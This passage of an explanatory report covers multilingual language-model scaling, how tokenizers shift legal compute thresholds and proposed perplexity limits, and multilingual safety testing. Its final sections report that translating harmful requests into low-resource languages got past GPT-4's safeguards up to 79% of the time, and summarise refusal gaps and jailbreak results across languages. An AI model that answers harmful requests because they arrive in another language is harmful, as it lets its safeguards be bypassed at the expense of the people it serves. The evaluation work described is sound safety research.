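The average score was −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. At face value, this means a language needed about 12% more of its own text when its partner used the same script, and about 20% more when it used a different one. At this model size, competition for parameters usually outweighed the benefit of transfer. The scores improved with larger models.

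English was the most useful partner overall, ranking among the five best for 19 of 30 languages, followed by French for 16. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but in other pairs, the fact that one language helped the other did not predict whether the reverse was true.

Sharing a script had a larger effect on transfer than belonging to the same language family. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the transfer comes from shared tokens. If so, the tokenizer affects how much training on one language helps with another, as well as how many tokens each language needs. The evidence is indirect because languages with the same script often also share borrowed words and subject matter. Longpre and colleagues also measured only 80 of the language pairs directly, and estimated the other scores from how a multilingual model changed when they trained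 it further on one language.

### Adding capacity without adding as much computation

Most of the ATLAS analysis concerns models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which store several versions (the "experts") of some of their parts and use only one or a few of them for each token. This adds parameters without adding much computation, which should help if languages are competing for parameters.

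Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested this with 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages. They compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages, at points where the original 12 had received the same number of training tokens. The average increase in error on those 12 languages was:

| Experts | Increase in error |
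|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model. When Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%. On FLORES-200, a set of translated texts from outside the training collection, the reduction was smaller, at 22% to 57%. Extra experts helped the 200-language models more on a grammar test but less on two tests of common sense.

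They also estimated the compute needed to go from 50 languages to 200 with 32 experts. The answer depends on what the developer wants to preserve:

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Compute |
|---|---|
| Same number of training tokens per language | 1.75× |
| Same average error | 1.92× |
| No language worse than before | 2.32× |

The first row is just the compute needed to process text in 150 more languages, without any competition between languages. Restoring the average takes only about 10% more compute than that, but it leaves 32 of the 50 original languages worse off. A company that reports one average score for all its languages could therefore add languages and make performance worse in most of the existing ones without the score changing.

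These multipliers are well below the 3.84 from ATLAS, which is also for four times as many languages. One reason is that Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same amount of text, while Dag and colleagues gave less to languages that had less available. The experts also lower the multipliers. But Dag and colleagues' models were small, using about 190 million parameters per token and a starting budget of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the exact multipliers may not apply to commercial models.

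### When the text runs out

The equal-compute comparison used languages with plenty of text on the web, which most languages lack. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of its training collections. The English collection has 187 billion tokens, even though it is a selection of educational pages. Swedish has 64 billion, Swahili 1.2 billion, Zulu 200 million and Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, 75 million. The gap in content is probably even wider, because the smaller languages tend to need more tokens for the same content.

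At the small budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the best English model in the first experiment trained on about 60 billion bytes of text. The whole Northern Sámi collection is well under a billion bytes, so even a budget that small would use it up quickly. A better tokenizer could reduce the compute needed to process the collection, but couldn't add any text to it.

A developer can train on the same text several times, but each pass teaches the model less. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, with D larger than U, then

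effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ],

where λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. As D grows, the effective amount approaches U × (1 + 1/λ) and can't go beyond it. Past a certain point, more compute spent on the same text achieves almost nothing.

In the ATLAS study, Longpre and colleagues trained single-language models in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, each with a tokenizer made for that language. As compute increased, error fell at nearly the same rate in all six languages until the Hindi and Swahili models ran short of fresh text and improved more slowly. Hindi and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in the study's dataset, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers.

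Dag and colleagues saw the effect in a larger model that they trained on 200 languages. At first, their formula predicted the model's errors badly, especially for languages whose text was repeated many times during training. Accounting for repetition cut the typical prediction error from 0.32 to 0.17.

For languages with little text, the most practical remedy is to train on text from other languages too. Longpre and colleagues used 2-billion-parameter models to compare training from scratch in one language with further training of a multilingual model. Training from scratch became better only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Glocker and colleagues added twelve languages to English, and their collection doesn't contain that much text in any of the twelve.

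Their own results suggest that text in the right language matters more than the tokenizer. They took an English model with 180 million parameters and trained it further on one language at a time, using Llama 3.3's tokenizer rather than one designed for those languages. In most of the twelve languages, the resulting models matched or beat multilingual models from Google and Alibaba on tests of grammar and prediction, even though the multilingual models had over 22 times as many parameters.

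None of these studies measures how much of the gap between English and another language comes from tokenization and how much from a shortage of text, but the two effects differ greatly in size. In the English experiments, splitting text into characters took six to eight times the compute, and milder splitting took little or no extra. English has about 2,500 times as much text as Northern Sámi, and no amount of compute fully makes up for that shortage. For most small languages, the shortage of text probably explains much more of the gap than tokenization does, though the tokenizer could still be a large part of the problem for a language with plenty of text and a very high token premium.

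## What tokenization does to compute thresholds in law

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If a tokenizer uses more tokens for a language, training a model of the same size on the same text in that language takes more compute, which brings the model closer to a legal compute threshold.

### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for this definition, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one at more than 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act itself presumes that models above a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, match the most advanced ones and therefore pose "systemic risk", such as a danger to public health or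 security across the EU.

US states have set their thresholds higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

| Training compute | Where | Main duties |
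|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The same, plus notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| One third of the original model's compute | EU | A company that modifies another company's model takes on duties for the modification |
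| 10²⁶ operations | California | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

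Neither of the first two EU thresholds is absolute. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can contest the presumption that it is one.

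### How the Commission counts compute

An annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. The other uses the formula from the earlier sections, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission doesn't adjust for language or tokenizer in either method. Switching to the chip-based method wouldn't remove the effect, because extra tokens keep the chips running for longer.

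Developers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This margin allows for uncertainty in the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, by which time the developer has normally fixed the tokenizer and can count the tokens. Developers who expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP have two weeks to notify the Commission, and must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it.

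The Commission counts repeated text in full every time a model trains on it, which matters for languages with little text. One of the annex's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Each repetition improves a model less, so a developer with a small collection of text can use a great deal of compute with little gain.

Developers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, meaning text that a model wrote, toward the 10²⁵ threshold, unless that data is publicly accessible. This rule seems to cover machine translation, which is an obvious way to get more text in a small language.

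Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters translates a trillion tokens of English into Hindi, with a token premium of 1.34. It reads 1 trillion tokens and writes 1.34 trillion, at two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 2.34 × 10¹² = 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training another model of the same size on the Hindi text takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.34 × 10¹² = 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

The translation therefore adds 58% to the compute the developer must count for this text. A developer who published the translations could leave out the added compute.

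### The same content in another language

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 12 trillion English tokens. Its training compute is

6 × 10¹¹ × 12 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below the EU's higher threshold. If the developer trained the same model on a translation of the whole text, the compute would grow by the token premium. These are the results with some of Serval's premiums:

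| Language and tokenizer | Token premium | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Hindi, Gemma 3 | 1.34 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| French, GPT-4o | 1.36 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Hindi, GPT-4o | 1.61 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Hindi, Qwen3 | 4.56 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Any premium above 1.39 takes this model over the threshold. A premium can also take a model over the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The annex's example with the least compute, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying its training tokens by a premium of 1.34 would take it just past 10²³ FLOP.

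The choice of tokenizer affects training compute even for a model trained only on English. Claude's tokenizer produced over 50% more tokens than the open ones on Serval's English news text. If that ratio held for a whole training text, the 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example would become about 1.1 × 10²⁵ with Claude's tokenizer. That is a bigger change than the one from translating the text into French and using GPT-4o's tokenizer.

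No developer could actually train the all-Hindi model in the table on fresh text, because there isn't nearly enough. Large models learn from a mix of languages, and the increase in compute depends on how much of the content is in each:

compute ÷ compute for the same content in English = 1 + Σ (share of content × (token premium − 1)).

If 20% of the content is in languages with a premium of 2, the sum is 0.2 × 1, so compute rises by 20%. The example model takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays under the threshold. A 20% increase changes the legal status only of models that would have taken between 8.3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in English. With a premium of 4.56, compute would rise by 71% if 20% of the content were in those languages, but by less than 4% if only 1% were.

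Developers usually describe their training mix in tokens, which makes a high-premium language look like a larger part of the content than it is. If 20% of the tokens are in languages with a premium of 2, those languages make up 11% of the content, and their premium adds 11% to the compute.

These figures are all calculated from the Commission's formula and measured premiums. They show how far language could move a model relative to a threshold, but they aren't evidence that this has happened to any real model.

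### The same compute in another language

A 100-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 16.7 trillion tokens. In Hindi, those tokens hold as much content as 12.4 trillion English tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer, or 3.7 trillion with Qwen3's. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a developer training in Hindi therefore reaches the threshold with 22% of the content that a developer training in English could use.

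Whether this is unfair depends on what the extra computation achieves. The AI Act uses compute as a sign of a model's capabilities, so the relevant comparison is between equally capable models. The premium can be misleading in this comparison because it assumes a fixed model size. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the best model size for each token length in English. Models using tokens half as long needed only 3% more compute to reach the same error at the largest budget, but models using single characters needed six to eight times as much. If other languages behave similarly at much larger budgets, a premium of 1.6 puts a developer at little disadvantage, while a tokenizer that splits most of the text into characters could make the threshold several times stricter.

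Switching languages also does little to help a developer get under a threshold. Among the tokenizers Serval tested, the lowest premium for Chinese was 0.95, which would reduce the example's compute by only 5%. The main risk from language differences is that the law will treat a weaker model like a stronger one.

A developer in that position can contest the classification when notifying the European Commission, by arguing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises including benchmark results and details such as the number of training examples, and the developer could also cite a high token premium. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a Hindi model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to explain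 an excess that came largely from the tokenizer.

### Adapting an existing model

Most developers who want a model for a smaller language start from someone else's. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

If the model keeps the same number of parameters, 6 × parameters appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. The rule then depends only on tokens:

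tokens used for the modification > ⅓ × tokens used for the original model.

For an original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion. A company adding Hindi would reach it with text equivalent to 3.7 trillion English tokens if Hindi's token premium is 1.34, or 1.1 trillion if it is 4.56. The European Commission chose a relative limit so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. It does, because the number of parameters cancels out, but the token premium cancels out only if the original model's training text had the same premium.

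Most adaptations need far less than the limit. The Swedish collection that Glocker and colleagues used has 64 billion tokens, just over 1% of 5 trillion, and most of their other languages had far fewer. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

A much lower limit can apply if the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. For an original without systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters on 700 billion tokens takes

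6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10¹¹ = 3.4 × 10²² FLOP,

which is just over the limit. Half as many tokens take 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, well below it. Two companies could therefore adapt the same model on the same content, one in English with 350 billion tokens and one in a language with a premium of 2, and only the second would become a provider.

The duties are fairly light, because they cover only the modification and the new training data. They are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, since the company must also test its version and manage the risks. But the fallback limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times higher. The fallback should also rarely apply to openly available models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, because anyone can estimate the compute from those figures.

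### Larger vocabularies

A developer can lower the premium with a larger multilingual vocabulary, but this adds parameters, the other number in the formula. Each new token needs an embedding and, in many models, a second list of numbers for calculating how likely that token is to come next. GPT-4o's tokenizer has 99,742 more tokens than GPT-4's. With 4,096 numbers in each list, moving to the larger vocabulary adds

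2 × 99,742 × 4,096 ≈ 817 million parameters.

That would make a model with 8 billion parameters about 10% larger. In a model with 100 billion parameters and 10,000 numbers per list, the increase would be only 2%. The Commission's formula also slightly overstates the compute, because it counts all parameters even though looking up a token's first list takes almost no arithmetic.

The larger vocabulary often saves more training compute than it adds. Hindi's premium fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's. If the number of English tokens stayed the same, a 10% larger model would take less total training compute as long as Hindi made up more than about 3% of the content. Below that share, the new vocabulary would reduce the total only if it also saved tokens in other languages.

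### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter. It tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training, and a threshold excludes the many small developers who couldn't afford to train a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use other evidence, such as tests of the model, to decide what its developer has to do.

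Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for compute thresholds to be a reliable way to limit risk. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and better data or techniques applied after pretraining can add capabilities with little compute. Hooker recommends updating thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

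Hooker's side can cite tokenization as another example of how models with equal compute can have very different training. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a Hindi text holds less than a quarter of the content of an English text with the same number of tokens. But for the mixed training texts that large developers use, the effect is probably closer to the 20% in the earlier example. A compute filter that separates models differing by factors of ten or a hundred can tolerate an error of that size, especially if the error only means that a few extra models get a closer look.

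Passing the EU's higher threshold triggers duties at once, so errors have more serious consequences than they would under Heim and Koessler's approach, though developers can contest the classification. Improvements in training methods are still a much bigger problem for compute thresholds than language is. They can make a model trained with less compute as capable as an older one above the threshold, and the guidelines have no automatic correction for that either.

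### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different way to compare models that would capture improvements in training methods as well as compute. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so developers should track how well their models do that. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits would be an industry standard, and no law uses them.

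*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity, also called the loss, is a model's average surprisal per token, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on perplexity is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

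Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That is about one bit per token, since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693.

A score per token depends on how much text each token holds:

perplexity = 2^(bits per byte × bytes per token).

Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with an error of one bit per byte. If the first model's tokenizer averages four bytes per token and the second's averages three, their perplexities are 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8. The second model looks much better, although both make the same total error on the text.

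Differences this large exist between current companies. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a post by a company that sells a website builder, lists how many tokens different tokenizers need for the same 2,888-character file of program code. Code is a relevant example because Raschka describes OpenAI's published scores as measurements on code. Suppose that a model with OpenAI's tokenizer had a log-perplexity of 0.69 on this file. The last column gives the score of a model that predicted the file equally well with another tokenizer:

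| Tokenizer | Tokens | Log-perplexity for the same total error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 681 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 0.60 |
| Claude, previous | 898 | 0.52 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 0.40 |

Every other model in the table would appear to have passed Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. One file can't give a reliable average for each tokenizer, but even the smallest difference between tokenizers here is larger than the range's 3% width.

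On the day OpenAI's proposal came out, Davidmanheim (2026) wrote in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the tokenizer wasn't hard. Davidmanheim still objected that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

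The OpenAI employees are right that the adjustment is simple. If everyone tests on the same text, a developer can convert one model's score to another's tokenizer:

adjusted log-perplexity = log-perplexity × own tokens ÷ other tokenizer's tokens.

For the code file, Claude's 0.40 becomes 0.40 × 1,178 ÷ 681 = 0.69 again. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes would work just as well. No similar conversion exists for training compute, because a model performs more operations when its text has more tokens, and some of those extra operations may improve the model.

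No shared test text exists yet. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the published curves are comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent organization could create a shared dataset fairly easily, but they are less sure how to tell honest changes from manipulation, for example if a company changes its tokenizer in an unusual way.

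The tokenizer may even distort OpenAI's comparison of its own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer shortened OpenAI's English greeting from 27 tokens to 24. If the total error stayed the same, the log-perplexity on the greeting would rise by 12.5%. On the Hindi greeting, which went from 90 tokens to 31, it would almost triple.

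If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its newer models predict text better than the curve suggests. This could partly explain why the curve shows little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The effect on code could be larger or smaller than on a greeting.

Correcting for the tokenizer doesn't make scores comparable across human languages. Even in bits per byte, a company that tested on more Hindi would get a lower score without having a better model, because Hindi text takes more bytes. Testing every company's model on the same text solves this for comparisons between companies, but someone still has to choose the languages in that text. If it contains only code, the score is little evidence of how capable a model is in Hindi.

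### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces what worked. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic pointed out that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of that stage, and that they could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

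Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The EU's compute threshold does cover reinforcement learning, because the Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar when perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other training data. If it also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed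 of progress. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem of gaming with a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They support a limit anyway, as long as an independent organization enforces it, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

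A company could also use a less obvious version of the same trick with languages. If the shared test text covered many languages, the company could raise its score by leaving some of them out of its training data, and its model would lose little ability in English or programming. Auditors would struggle to call this cheating, because many developers already train on very little text in most languages. Reporting a separate score for each language would expose the omission, and basing the limit on the English and code scores would remove the incentive.

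## Safety tests of released models in many languages

Training compute is at best a rough guide to what a model can do, and it can't show whether the model will help with a harmful request in Somali. To find out, researchers give the model the same harmful requests in several languages and grade the answers. Careful tests also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

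A model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal or another safe reply, help with the harm, or give an answer that is off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Graders also check whether the model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Early tests found large gaps between languages. In a 2023 study cited in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), translation into low-resource languages (those with little digital text) got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. A 2024 study described in *PowerBench* (2026) found that four models gave unsafe answers more often in every non-English language tested than in English.

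### How to count incoherent answers

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the tester counts answers that neither refuse nor help. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models from 2024 on 100 harmful requests, in English and in Somali. Dahir, a native speaker, checked the translations.

| | English: refused | English: helped | English: unclear | Somali: refused | Somali: helped | Somali: unclear |
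|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Total | 379 | 21 | 0 | 97 | 30 | 273 |

The models refused in 95% of answers in English but only 24% in Somali, while the share of answers that gave harmful help rose only from 5% to 7.5%. Most of the Somali answers were unclear. A tester who counted every answer without harmful help as safe would rate the models 95% safe in English and 92.5% safe in Somali, and would conclude that the two languages hardly differed.

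Of the 30 harmful Somali answers, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, so even that count overstates the danger. All nine came from Gemma 2, which also refused far more Somali requests than the other models did. Its better Somali seems to have increased both refusals and usable harmful answers.

Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma 2 gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Aya and Llama to 2%, and Qwen to none. Much of the drop in refusals therefore reflects how badly these models handle Somali in general.

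According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with fewer resources but still answer the harmless ones. This doesn't rule out a general breakdown in those languages, because a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the harmless answers are any good. In Dahir's test, Llama refused none of the harmless Somali requests but gave a helpful answer to only one.

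A low rate of harmful answers can also mislead, because a model may have tried to answer and failed rather than refused. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that could look up web pages before answering. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, which makes them look safer outside English. But in a sample of the answers that were not harmful, 70.1% of the English ones were refusals, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Many of the rest were failed attempts to answer.

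Larger models did better. Among those with 27 to 31 billion parameters, refusals made up 55% to 81% of the harmless answers, depending on the language. For commercial models whose parameters are not public, the range was 66% to 92%.

### Four West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark published in March, tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests per language. The reported rates are approximate, and the last column converts them to the nearest whole number of requests.

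| | Refusal rate | Requests refused, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 13 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 8 |
| Igbo | 50% | 7 |
| Hausa | 40% | 6 |
| Igala | 35% | 5 |

Faruna links the order of the languages to how much text each has online, but the sample is too small to rank the four languages. The results for Yoruba and Igala differ by only three requests, and Igala's refusal rate (five out of 14) has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 61%.

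The paper also defines a score for the share of English refusals that disappears in another language:

share lost = 1 − (refusal rate in L ÷ refusal rate in English).

For Igala this gives 1 − 35 ÷ 90 = 0.61, but the published score is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The scores for the other three languages have the same error.

The test probably exaggerates the gap, because the requests differ in wording as well as language. The English requests are short and direct, while the others add cultural context and were written by Faruna in each language, not translated. Faruna argues that language matters more than wording, but gives no refusal rates for English requests worded like the others.

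The second is the grader, a program that searches the answer for English refusal phrases such as "I can't". It also treats answers under 20 words as likely refusals, but it would usually count a longer refusal in Yoruba as harmful help. Faruna acknowledges this error, which could explain much of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Faruna documents, for each of the four languages, a harmful answer to a request that produced none in English.

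Faruna attributes the gap partly to tokenization, but a test of a model's answers alone cannot identify the cause. Low-resource languages tend to have less pretraining text, less safety training and higher token premiums, and any of these could reduce refusals. Somali and the four languages in LSR use mainly Latin letters, so the extra bytes that UTF-8 needs for a script like Devanagari can explain little of these results.

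### Languages with more text

Government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps when they jointly tested models in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first published the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The languages were English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

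The institutes sent two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 requests per language. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model is which. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese lagged, as did Swahili.

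Results differed between types of request, which the average does not show. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with English about 8% behind the best language for one model and 14% behind for the other. Results in Cantonese were not clearly different from those in English, but the Cantonese test left out jailbreaks and both kinds of crime.

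The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category.

Newer commercial models differ very little in safety between widely spoken languages, at least in Anthropic's own tests. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

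Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, combines results for the same seven languages into a single rate. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), 94.67% of answers were harmless. On the claude.ai website, which uses a system prompt, 99.53% were. Over-refusal was 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% on the website.

A pooled rate limits how bad any one language can be. If each of the seven had the same number of requests, and all the harmful answers came from one language, that language's rate of harmful answers would be

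7 × (100% − 99.53%) = 3.3%

on the website, but 37% without the system prompt. So the website figure leaves little room for a gap, while the other figure could hide a large one. "Harmless" here means only that the answer did not help with the harm, so an incoherent answer would also count, although that should be rare in languages this large.

In at least one company's product, the safety gap between English and other large languages has nearly closed for direct requests. The joint exercise suggests that jailbreaks are harder to handle outside English, but it used older models. The clearest remaining gaps are in low-resource languages, though the evidence from Somali and West African languages comes from small or older models.

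Anthropic tests its models' abilities in many more languages than it uses for these safety requests. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, so it can evidently understand requests in many languages that the safety test doesn't cover.

### Which languages researchers test

The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues shows that safety tests cover languages unevenly. They started with about 1,500 papers on the safety of language models in multilingual and low-resource settings and kept 50. The broad benchmarks for which they give language counts each cover 10 to 17 languages. Other benchmarks are regional, such as one for Kazakh and Russian and one for 12 Indian languages.

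Lemofouet and colleagues describe at least five safety benchmarks for South-East Asia and three for all of Africa: LSR; UbuntuGuard, which is based on local policies; and Uhura, which mainly tests whether models give truthful answers.

PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless requests that several research teams use, covers 14 languages from many families. Only one of the languages, Yoruba, is truly low-resource, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). Results on PolyRefuse are therefore better evidence about differences between language families than about languages with very little text.

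The review may have missed some local work because it includes only studies written in English from large academic databases. Lemofouet and colleagues also used keyword filters and an AI model to narrow the selection before they chose the final 50 studies themselves.

### Translations that change the test

Many of these tests use machine translations of English requests, which can differ in meaning from the originals. In the joint exercise, machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin wording, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

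Translation errors can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, the model may reasonably answer it, and a grader who reads the English original will mark the answer as unsafe. If the translation makes no sense, the model may reply with something irrelevant, which some tests count as safe.

A correct translation can still fail as a test in another country. One request in the joint exercise concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The graders of the Cantonese answers judged them by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright expired there in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse those users.

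Test sets translated from English also miss harms that the originals don't cover. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an open OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated set is unlikely to include questions about those products.

Local researchers can write requests in their own language to cover such harms, but the results are harder to compare with results in English. LSR has this problem because its requests differ in wording as well as language. A test could avoid it by translating the local requests into English and giving the model both versions.

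### Graders that work less well outside English

AI graders make it affordable to grade thousands of answers, but they can be less reliable in some languages. In the joint exercise, people and an AI grader both judged the answers, and they disagreed on:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
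| English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili | 5% or less each |

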